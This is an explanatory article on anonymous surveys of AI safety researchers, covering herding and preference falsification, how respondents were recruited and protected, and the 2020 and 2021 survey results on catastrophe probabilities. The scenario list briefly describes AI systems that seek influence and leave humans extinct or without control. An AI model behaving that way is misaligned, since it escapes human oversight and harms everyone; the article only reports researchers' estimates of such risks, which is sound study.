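# Anonymous surveys of AI safety researchers on risk and research priorities

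## What the surveys ask and why private answers might matter

Anonymous surveys of AI safety researchers collect the opinions of people who work on reducing the dangers of advanced AI, and publish them without linking answers to named respondents. Some are only semi-anonymous, because they reveal who took part or where the respondents work, but not who gave which answer. The main ones are an August 2020 survey on how an AI catastrophe might happen, Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey on how likely one is, and a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio on how researchers see their own field. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety.

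Some questions ask for a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. The claim is usually that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Each survey words this differently, so percentages from two surveys may be answers to different questions. Other questions ask which research agendas deserve more people and money. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared method and goal, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). Many of these agendas belong to alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

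Someone choosing a research agenda after finishing a doctorate can see which teams are hiring, what her future colleagues publish and what they argue for in public. Some of them have also given a probability of catastrophe under their own names (an attributed estimate). But she doesn't know what doubts a senior researcher has about his own programme, or which agenda he would pick if he were starting again. Funders have the same problem, with more money at stake. The case for an anonymous survey depends on private opinions differing from public ones, because otherwise people could learn the same things from what researchers already say publicly. Social scientists have described several ways this difference can arise, which call for different remedies.

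### Following others

Two papers published in 1992 showed independently how sensible people can all end up making the same mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives everyday examples, including diners who pick a restaurant because it is popular and academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "information cascade". A cascade begins when people's choices stop depending on their private signals, meaning the evidence or judgement they hold independently of what others have said or done. This can happen even if nobody is timid or enjoys conforming, and everyone reasons correctly from what they can see.

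As an example with invented numbers, suppose that interpretability and evaluations are at first equally likely to be the agenda that reduces risk more. Each researcher has a private signal, perhaps from a small experiment, that points to the better agenda 70% of the time. The researchers choose an agenda one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons behind them.

Ada chooses first. Her signal favours interpretability, so she takes it. Ben's signal also favours interpretability, and he joins her. Cleo's signal favours evaluations, but she can infer the other two signals from Ada's and Ben's choices. Ada had nothing else to go on, and Ben would have chosen evaluations if his signal had favoured them, assuming that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows his own signal. Cleo's signal cancels one of theirs, and the remaining one leaves her with a 70% probability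 that interpretability is the better agenda, so she joins despite her own signal. Dev sees three people working on interpretability, but he learns nothing from Cleo's choice, because she would have joined whatever her signal had been. He is therefore in the same position as Cleo was, and he joins too, as does everyone after him.

Ada and Ben both have correct signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both have wrong ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. When they agree, they start a cascade, and the crowd is wrong in 0.09/0.58 of those cases, or about 16%. When they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that ten researchers choose without starting a cascade is only about 1%.

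The 16% error rate is that of two people, and it stays the same when two hundred more join them. If fifteen researchers instead published their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 95% of the time.

The 16% also depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Banerjee assumes that they follow their own signal, an assumption chosen to keep herding to a minimum. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin. With a coin toss, Ben might have joined Ada despite a contrary signal, and about 25% of cascades are wrong when signals are 70% accurate.

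Reputation makes matters worse. If Ada's signal is known to be even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Ben defers to her at once and the whole field rests on one person's evidence. Later researchers would do better if Ada were slightly less reliable than they are, because Ben would then decide for himself and they could learn from his choice. In science, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the adoption of a theory to depend on the reputation of the people who first proposed it, because few people, even among physicists, can examine the evidence on every major theory.

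AI safety fits this picture only in part. In these models, people see each other's choices but never explain their own, whereas AI safety researchers publish their arguments. Academic credit also goes mostly to whoever is first, and Banerjee finds that a larger prize for the first person to choose correctly discourages herding, although people still join a crowd once it is big enough. Researchers can also cluster without inferring anything from each other's choices, since an agenda may be more productive when others are building tools and training newcomers for it. A crowded agenda is therefore weak evidence of a cascade.

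If there is a cascade, every signal from Cleo's onwards is lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only their predecessors' actions with people who see their predecessors' signals. In the second case, a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the crowd's choice. A survey might move a field some way towards that second case, and it has an advantage over watching careers, which show only whether a researcher joined a team. Banerjee points out that this kind of herding arises when choices are too coarse to reveal the information behind them. If each person instead announces a number that varies with her evidence, the people after her can work out what she knew, and the guesses converge on the truth. Cleo and Ben make the same career choice, but her credence in interpretability is 70%, while Ben, who has two signals in favour and none against, would put his at 84%.

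A cascade may also be easy to break. In the example, one public result as reliable as a single researcher's signal is enough to send the next person back to her own evidence, however many have joined by then. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a weaker result is enough under their coin-toss rule. They also calculate that if people's signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public release raises that to 0.86 on average, and ten raise it to 0.98.

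The same paper shows, however, that a noisy disclosure before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first people to choose rely on it and their choices then reveal less to those who choose later. The paper's example is oat bran, which became popular because of early reports that it lowered cholesterol and lost its following when a new study contradicted them. A small, badly sampled survey published early in a field's development could plausibly do the same for a research agenda.

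### Hiding an unpopular view

Cleo is candid and would tell a colleague who asked that she finds interpretability more promising. Other people publicly express views they don't hold, and the standard account of why they do this comes from the study of revolutions.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tries to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone, even the revolutionaries. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it could succeed. Kuran distinguishes the preference people express in public from their private preference, which he defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot. Preference falsification means expressing a preference that differs from the private one.

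In Kuran's model a person with private preference *x* picks the public position *y* that maximises

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the benefit to reputation, and it grows with the share of people who already support the position. N is the satisfaction of acting with integrity, and it shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. The formula leaves out the merits of the political outcome because one person hardly affects it. It implies that people with the strongest private views resist pressure to lie the longest, since they would lose the most satisfaction by lying. It also implies that an unpopular regime can look secure for years and then lose its support after a minor shock, as each defection makes the next one easier.

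The same thing could happen with a dominant research agenda, or a respectable probability of doom, in place of the regime. The distortion could run in either direction. A researcher at an AI company who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% might tell an interviewer 10%. Someone whose friends and funders all give high numbers might find it more comfortable to round up. Their career choices would not settle what they privately believe. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He reveals that he would rather riot than not, but he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

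Anonymity is the remedy for falsification because an anonymous questionnaire is close to a secret ballot, and Kuran defines a private preference by what such a ballot would show. But anonymity works only to the extent that respondents trust it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, a critique of the idea that robots could learn social norms by polling people, argues that people who expect disapproval may misstate their preferences when questioned, just as they do elsewhere. In a field where many people know each other, a respondent might reasonably wonder whether an unusual set of answers will identify her.

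### Misjudging what the group thinks

People who hide their views also deprive one another of information. Kuran's later article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now out of Never*, says that by suppressing their dislike of the status quo, East Europeans misled everyone about the chances of an uprising, "including themselves." Social psychologists call the resulting condition pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members believe.

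The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts an early case. Around 1930, the psychologist Daniel Katz surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. Those in favour wrongly believed that they were the minority.

People can misjudge their group's views even when everyone in it is sincere, because in a large group they can observe only some of the members, and those tend to be the most vocal. A 1972 study at Vassar College, which then had a liberal ethos, found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Its author blamed a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and faculty. Prison guards and inmates made a similar mistake, each group believing its own members were more hard-line than they were, because the hardliners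 tended to appoint themselves as spokesmen. If the AI safety researchers who write and speak the most also hold unusual views, newcomers will take those views for the field's.

Anonymity alone would not correct this error. A survey has to ask respondents for their own views and then ask a second-order question, how they think their community would answer. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* describes the standard comparison between the average prediction and the average actual view. Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error, so a group in which half the respondents guess too high and half too low does not have it. Respondents with high credences may also expect high credences from others, a tendency psychologists call false consensus. Finding that tendency is not enough, because it can occur with or without pluralistic ignorance. If a survey does find a shared error, its authors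 also have to publish the result so that the group can learn of it.

*The Illusion of Disapproval*, a 2026 study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, predicts that working teachers will misjudge their colleagues' attitudes less than students will, because teachers know those attitudes at first hand and students have to guess from indirect cues. By the same reasoning, AI safety researchers who share an office should judge each other's views fairly well, and the larger errors should come from people who know the field mainly through its publications.

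### Why a belief is not a signal

Even a perfectly honest survey is seriously limited because respondents report their private beliefs rather than their private signals. Those beliefs include whatever each respondent has concluded from watching other people.

The cascade example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that evaluations is the better agenda, but Ada and Ben both happened to get signals favouring interpretability, and thirteen people have joined them on it. Typically, nine of the thirteen would have private signals favouring evaluations and four would have signals favouring interpretability. Someone who could see all fifteen signals would count nine for evaluations and six for interpretability, and would put a 93% probability on evaluations being the better agenda.

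If the fifteen answer an anonymous survey with complete candour, the nine with contrary signals each give interpretability 70%, the four with supporting signals give it 93%, and Ada and Ben give it 84%. All fifteen favour the wrong agenda, with an average credence of 78%. Every answer reflects Ada's and Ben's two signals, so a reader who treats the answers as fifteen separate pieces of evidence counts those two signals fifteen times.

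The other signals can still be recovered from the gap between the 70s and the 93s, but only by an analyst who knows who had watched whom before making up their minds, and anonymous results leave that out. Survey designers can ask respondents to set their colleagues' opinions aside and report only their own impression. This probably helps, although it is doubtful that many people can say what they would think about AI risk if they had never read anyone else on it.

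Even when nobody defers, pooling fifteen signals gives 95% accuracy only if the signals are independent. Fifteen researchers who formed their views by reading the same few essays have far less evidence than fifteen independent signals would provide, and having more people read those essays would not add any.

### Two claims to test

Advocates of these surveys can make two testable claims. The first, divergence, is that researchers' private answers differ from what they say in public or from what they believe their colleagues think. Comparing anonymous answers with attributed estimates can help show whether researchers hide their views. Comparing their own answers with their predictions of how others will answer can help show whether there is pluralistic ignorance. Neither comparison would reveal a cascade, because someone in a cascade, like Cleo, gives the same answer in public and in private.

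The other claim is that publishing the answers changed where money and researchers went. The theory does make a prediction about this. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity in a cascade is fragile, while conformity that rests on sanctions, or on the advantages of doing what others do, grows more robust as more people join. If researchers crowded into an agenda mainly because they inferred its merits from one another's choices, a survey with new information should change their choices fairly easily. If grants, jobs and shared tools keep them there, they may say in a survey that the agenda is overrated and still keep working on it.

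## How respondents are chosen and their identities protected

A survey can test these claims only if the right people answer it and feel safe answering honestly. The organisers of the main surveys chose respondents and protected their identities in very different ways.

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to researchers at about a dozen safety and governance organisations. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to people at five organisations as well as his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers tend to rate the risk from AI very high. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* was an open call on public forums in early 2024. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked people who had written technical papers to rate research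 areas. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees. Later that year Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers. The table also includes AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers in general.

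| Survey | Population | Invited | Answered | Route of recruitment | Form of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 (56%) | Invitations to staff of chosen organisations and to independent researchers | Summary statistics only |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Researchers on long-term AI topics | About 117 | 44 (38%) | Direct messages, and representatives at five organisations | Public spreadsheet without names; optional employer and comments |
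| AE Studio, early 2024 | Alignment researchers | No count exists | About 125 | Open forum posts; $40 to charity per eligible respondent | Public individual data without names; list of employers |
| O'Brien and colleagues, December 2024 to March 2025 | Researchers on AI reliability and security | 515 | 53 (10%) | Invitations, mainly to first authors of cited papers | Anonymous online form; averages for each research area |
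| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Leaders attending the event | Not published | 59 who agreed to publication | Questionnaire for attendees | Summary figures and unattributed quotes |
| CaML, 2026 | Panel of researchers | Not published | 14 | Organisers' choice of panel | Names public; mostly averages, with some answers shown as unlabelled dots |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | About 18,500 (implied) | 2,778 (15%) | Publication record | Results without names |

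Nobody can compute a response rate for the AE Studio, Summit or CaML surveys, because anyone who read the forums could fill in AE Studio's form, and the other two organisers did not publish how many people they asked.

Some of the other counts are rough. Bensinger's 117 includes one figure a representative gave from memory and a guess at how many people in an 85-person chat channel at OpenAI fitted his description. O'Brien and colleagues report a response rate of 10.6%, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. They put AI Impacts' rate at 15%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 2,778 respondents to that survey. Together, these figures imply about 18,500 invitations.

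The higher a survey's response rate, the less its results can misrepresent the people it invited. Suppose that 60% of the 75 respondents in August 2020 had agreed with some statement. If all 60 people who didn't reply disagreed, the share among all 135 would be 33%, and if they all agreed, it would be 78%. If 60% of the IAPS respondents agreed, the share among all 515 people invited could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Real non-response is rarely that lopsided, and a low rate doesn't bias the results if people ignored the invitation for reasons unrelated to their views. But when the rate is 10%, readers have to take it almost entirely on trust that the respondents are representative.

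### What each route selects for

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. This excludes people who read the arguments once, found them weak and went back to other work. They did not approach OpenAI or DeepMind, so they learned little about researchers at the companies building the most capable systems. They included independent researchers recommended by the organisations they did approach, which favours people with friends there.

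Bensinger did include both companies, but he relied on a representative at each organisation to decide who counted as a researcher on long-term AI topics. The representative at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute counted generously and thought five to eight of the recipients might not qualify. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer. Bensinger also warned that some recipients knew from an earlier forum debate that he considered the risk high, which might have influenced their answers. MIRI staff made up about 15% of those invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, and their high estimates raised his averages.

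The length of a questionnaire also affects who answers it. Bensinger suspected that his two-question survey drew busier and less interested people than the longer 2020 survey did. AE Studio's form was long and included a personality test, and one reader who gave up partway predicted that the sample would lean towards junior people who put a low value on their time.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of its sample had funding and about 75% had done this work for more than a year. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. But only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, and most were under 30, so the reader was at least partly right. A young sample might reflect a young field, but nobody can tell without a reliable count of alignment researchers by age and experience.

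An open call reaches people who appear on no organisation's staff list, but it also lets respondents decide for themselves whether they are alignment researchers. When a reader asked who qualified, AE Studio encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. The reward, available only to grant-funded researchers, was a donation to a safety organisation of the respondent's choice, which appeals most to people who already like those organisations. AE Studio lists 93 donations, so about three-quarters of the respondents earned one.

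O'Brien and colleagues instead recruited through publications. They listed 105 research areas, cited example papers for each, and mainly invited those papers' first authors. This method depends less on personal connections, but it favours agendas that already have well-known papers. Respondents also chose the categories that matched their expertise, so they were rating the areas in which they had built their careers. Although the invitations covered the categories fairly evenly, the replies were uneven. No area under fairness, privacy, ethics or accountability received the three ratings that the analysis required, so all 20 of those areas were left out of the ranking, and a funder could easily mistake their absence for a low score.

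AI Impacts also recruits by publication record, but its respondents needn't work on safety or be interested in it. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on people who came to a Harvard event on the subject and answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, their mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original question. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap, though the event's organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and asked more than two years later.

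The Summit and CaML had the most control over who answered. The Summit's organisers decided whom to invite, and some readers disputed how well the guest list represented the field. CaML's panel had 14 people, so a few choices could skew it. A commenter counted about five of them as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience and two more as focused on suffering. CaML accepted the criticism.

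CaML also opened its polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum readers −1.2, the widest gap in the survey. The forum readers are not a neutral benchmark because they chose to take part, and they saw clarifications that CaML added after hearing from the panel. Even so, if half the panel had been different people, the panel could well have disagreed with the statement on average.

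### Agreeing to answer and agreeing to publication

The Summit's organisers published the answers of the 59 people who consented, and they acknowledge that this further biases a sample already biased by who attended. A researcher might tell the organisers of a private meeting that her own agenda has stalled but not want the remark published, even anonymously. The people who withhold consent may therefore be those whose private opinions, which an anonymous survey is meant to collect, differ most from their public ones.

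Suppose 80 people answer a survey and 20 of them hold an unpopular view. Half of those 20 refuse to have their answers published, as do six of the other 60. The unpopular view then appears in 10 of the 64 published responses, or 16%, although 25% of respondents hold it. The published sample could also overrepresent unusual opinions, since some people who hold them are keen to spread them.

The Summit's organisers did not publish the number of refusals, though doing so would have exposed nobody, so readers can't judge how much the refusals might have affected the results. Organisers could also ask for consent to include answers in averages separately from consent to publish quotes and individual answers, since many people who would refuse publication would presumably still allow averaging.

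### Grades of anonymity

An anonymous survey may hide respondents' identities from its organisers or only from its readers. O'Brien and colleagues collected responses anonymously, which protected respondents even from the organisers but meant that the organisers could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields. Bensinger removed names from his spreadsheet before publishing it, so respondents who had given their names relied on him to keep them private. AE Studio described its form as anonymous but offered to send each researcher a report comparing their results with the field's, so anyone who wanted the report presumably had to leave some contact details.

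The published results of the August 2020 survey included only summary statistics, with fuller results offered on request. Bensinger published every pair of probabilities, along with the respondent's employer if given, whether the person did technical or strategy research, and any comments.

In a field of a few hundred people, a respondent's employer, type of work and answers can together be enough to identify them. About 17 of the people Bensinger invited worked at MIRI. If half of them did only technical research, a row marked "MIRI" and "technical" would belong to one of eight or nine people, all of whom know each other. A comment could reveal which one if it repeated an argument or phrase that person often uses, and the probabilities could do the same if the respondent had already given similar numbers in public.

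Of the 44 respondents to Bensinger's survey, 17 left the employer field blank, some perhaps to protect their anonymity. On average, these 17 put the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended at about 45%, compared with about 28% for respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. People with high estimates may have been more careful to hide where they worked, but some of the 17 may have been MIRI staff, which would produce the same pattern.

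Some respondents to AE Studio's survey might also be identifiable from its public data. The sample of about 125 had nine men for every woman, so it included only 12 or 13 women, and just four respondents called themselves conservative. AE Studio also listed about two dozen employers, some of them tiny, and released the raw data with a filtering tool. A colleague who recognised someone's row could learn that person's score on a neuroticism scale and their views on alignment research.

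CaML designed its panel to be semi-anonymous. For most statements, the results show only the average and spread of the panel's answers. For a few, they also show individual answers as separate dots, along with unattributed quotes, and a reader trying to match a dot or a quote to a person has 14 names to choose from. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, opened the polls to everyone after the panel had answered, and one of the 14 then commented on several of the same statements under his own name. He was free to do so, but if his comments helped a reader recognise his quotes, the other 13 would be slightly easier to identify.

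Organisers can easily reduce these risks. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents for their type of employer, such as a university or a company, which identifies far fewer people than the employer's name would. Organisers can also publish comments separately from the numbers. But both precautions lose information. Without the employer field, nobody could have seen how MIRI staff influenced Bensinger's averages. Some comments in his survey make sense only beside the numbers. For example, one respondent who gave 50% explained that on a narrower reading of the question the answer would be nearer 15%.

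### Answering with a coin

Randomised response, a method from survey statistics, protects respondents even if everyone learns what they answered, because chance decides some of the answers.

Suppose the Summit's organisers had asked whether respondents would choose a different research agenda if they were starting again. Each respondent flips two coins in private. If both land heads, she flips a third coin and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Otherwise, she answers truthfully. She therefore tells the truth with probability *p* = 0.75, and nobody else knows whether a particular "yes" came from her or from the coin.

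The organisers can still estimate the share of the whole group who would truthfully say yes. Coin flips decide a fraction 1 − *p* of the answers, and half of those are "yes", so

observed share = *p* × true share + (1 − *p*)/2,

which rearranges to

true share = (observed share − (1 − *p*)/2) / *p*.

If the true share is 30%, the organisers should expect 0.75 × 30% + 12.5% = 35% of respondents to answer "yes". Reversing the calculation gives (35% − 12.5%)/0.75 = 30%.

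The protection makes the estimate less precise. If 59 people answer a direct question truthfully and 30% say yes, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/59), or about 6 percentage points. With randomised response it is √(0.35 × 0.65/59)/0.75, or about 8 points. The 95% interval widens from roughly 18–42% to 14–46%, and the organisers would need about 114 respondents to match the precision of the direct question. In a sample this small, the formula can even give a negative share, as it would if only seven of the 59 said "yes".

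The protection is also incomplete. In this example, someone who learns that a respondent said "yes" should raise the probability that this is her true answer from 30% to 75%. Reducing *p* to 0.5 lowers the latter figure to about 56%, but raises the standard error to nearly 13 percentage points.

None of the surveys in the table appears to have used the method. It would suit the most sensitive yes-or-no questions in the larger samples, but would do little for a panel of 14. Organisers can turn a credence into a yes-or-no question by asking whether it exceeds 50%. The method also depends on respondents following the coins, and someone afraid of being seen to say "yes" may refuse to, even when the coins require it. A free-text box next to the question would undo the protection.

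### Own views and borrowed ones

Even respondents who feel safe may report opinions they have largely taken from others. A commenter on Bensinger's results, surprised by how widely the answers varied, proposed asking separately for respondents' "inside view", meaning what their own reasoning suggests, and their "all-things-considered view", which also takes account of what other people think. The commenter predicted that the second set of answers would vary less.

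In the earlier example, all fifteen researchers favoured interpretability, the worse agenda, because they had followed Ada and Ben. If a survey had also collected their inside views, nine would have given interpretability 30% and six 70%. Most of the inside views would have favoured the right agenda, and the gap between the two sets of answers would have shown how much people were deferring.

A researcher's all-things-considered view is more useful to a reader who can consult only one researcher, since it draws on more evidence. Inside views are better for averaging 59 answers, because averaging all-things-considered views would count the opinions of a few widely read people many times.

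Another participant in the same discussion suggested that people with less expertise defer to what they take to be the expert consensus, which they may know mainly from public statements. If experts shade their estimates in public, respondents who trust those estimates could repeat the error in an anonymous survey, even when they answer honestly.

Some organisers have tried to exclude borrowed opinions, but without measuring them. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to skip any risk scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to skip areas they didn't know well. AE Studio asked respondents for their own view and for what they thought the community believed, but a respondent can predict the community's view accurately without giving it any weight in her own. None of the surveys appears to have asked for both an inside view,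 formed without deferring to others, and an all-things-considered view, which takes others' opinions into account. Bensinger's form allowed one probability per question, so a respondent who wrote 30% might have reached that number alone, or might have started at 5% or 70% and moved towards her colleagues' estimates.

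## Two surveys of 2020 and 2021 that put different numbers on the risk

In August 2020, the median respondent to one survey of AI safety researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10%. Nine months later, in a survey that went to several of the same organisations, the median answer to a narrower question was 30%. Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many respondents have probably changed their minds since. The gap between the two medians is still a good test of how much a survey's result depends on who answers it and how the organisers ask the question.

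### Five ways an AI catastrophe could happen

The 2020 survey was mainly about how a catastrophe would come about. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The name comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
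- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, humans die out or lose all control over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
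- War: humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without advances in AI.
- Misuse: one or more people or groups deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, other than in such a war.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for the rest, because a few people gave very high answers. Few individual researchers considered the scenarios about equally likely, even though the averages were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

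Respondents' answers for "Superintelligence" differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues calculated that the average difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The actual disagreement was therefore nearly half as large as it would be in a completely polarised field.

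They also report that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. This is weaker evidence because six probabilities that add up to 100% average less than 17%, and anyone who gives 50% to one scenario has to give 10% or less to at least one of the others.

Respondents did not fall into obvious schools of thought. Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, and Clarke replied that the correlations were weak. He added that they might have been stronger if respondents had not been told to skip scenarios they had barely thought about.

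Scott Alexander, who had seen the full paper that the organisers did not publish, reports one pattern in his Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People who worked on policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while people who worked on technical problems were slightly more worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. Reading from graphs, Alexander put the difference at something like 15% against 10%. People may choose work that addresses their fears, or they may come to fear what they work on. Either way, the averages depend on how many people of each kind the organisers invited.

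Respondents had little confidence in their answers. They rated how sure they were on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), and the median was 2.

### The scenarios nobody had written up

Some respondents described what they had in mind when they gave probability to "other scenarios". Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the five on the list. The survey did what its advocates hope for by revealing that many researchers thought the likeliest catastrophe might be one that nobody had described properly, which readers could not have learned from the field's publications.

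The organisers did not publish the descriptions, but Martin had access to all of them and summarises their themes in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Some respondents worried about societies that automate their critical infrastructure and become fragile. Others expected values, institutions and human abilities to erode gradually, or AI systems to run bureaucracies without human oversight. Some imagined a world that is perfectly stable but much worse than it could have been.

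Martin also says that, going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40% of the probability, but separate medians can't be added to get a combined share. The median combined probability for the three scenarios about misaligned AI was 50%, so if each person's answers added up to 100%, the median for everything else was also 50%.

The 20% in the catch-all category is shared among all the unlisted scenarios, so it isn't evidence that any one of them is likelier than the listed ones. Some respondents may also have used the category for probability they didn't know where else to put, which would fit with their low confidence.

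The organisers also asked how respondents' views had changed. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". This may partly reflect a retreat from the field's founding worry, but Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may simply have come to think that something else would happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. For example, someone who in 2014 thought AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave "Superintelligence" 90% of that, might later have raised the total to 30% and given "Superintelligence" 30% of it. Its share would have fallen by two-thirds while its overall probability stayed at 9%.

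The organisers also decided that the label had probably been a mistake, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and they had named just one of them after the book.

They mainly recommended studying the neglected scenarios in more detail, since "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than others that respondents considered about as likely. In 2023 a reader tried to derive priorities from the numbers. He matched each scenario with a field of research that might prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might reduce the danger of both war and misaligned AI. The reader answered that uncertainty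 is itself a reason to spread effort across several fields. That is a fair point, but the survey adds little to it. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would also spread effort widely, and would give estimates close to the survey's five scenarios at 10% to 12.5% and catch-all at 20%.

### An overall estimate in a forum comment

The published summary left out the overall probability of catastrophe, but one of the organisers gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10% in a comment on Bensinger's results. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

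Respondents also estimated the risk if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism, three overlapping movements that had supplied much of the early interest in the subject. The mean estimate was 32% and the median 25%. Taken at face value, these answers imply that respondents expected their own movement's future work to remove a large part of the risk. They may be right, but people in most professions would probably make a similar claim about the importance of their own work.

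These figures are based on a very broad definition of existential catastrophe due to AI. An existential catastrophe meant the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. It counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers misaligned systems, misuse and war, and a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what was possible.

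*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* even covers catastrophes caused by too little AI. In the comments, a reader asked about a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

### Bensinger's two questions

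Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked two questions about how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. Question 1 was about this happening because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and question 2 was about it happening because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

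A note explained that question 1 involved a comparison with a world that had made an enormous effort. Respondents could imagine ten thousand leading researchers, running as digital copies of human minds, working on the problem for 200 subjective years well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all of the work humans do. Someone who believed AI would probably go wrong even after all that research should therefore give a lower answer to question 1 than to question 2.

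The mean answer was about 30% for question 1 and about 40% for question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher answer to question 2, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to question 1. Several of the 29 commented that companies or governments might not apply a solution even if researchers found one. The respondent with the widest gap, who answered 20% and 90%, considered technical research necessary but nowhere near sufficient. One of the five who gave a higher answer to question 1 thought that a massive research effort might also solve coordination problems between people, so the lack of such an effort would do more harm.

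Bensinger's public spreadsheet gives the following results by employer. They leave out one person who answered with ranges.

| Employer | Respondents | Question 1, mean | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 4 | 16% | 35% | 43% |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 10 | 19% | 27% | 15% |
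| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 35% |
| All | 43 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

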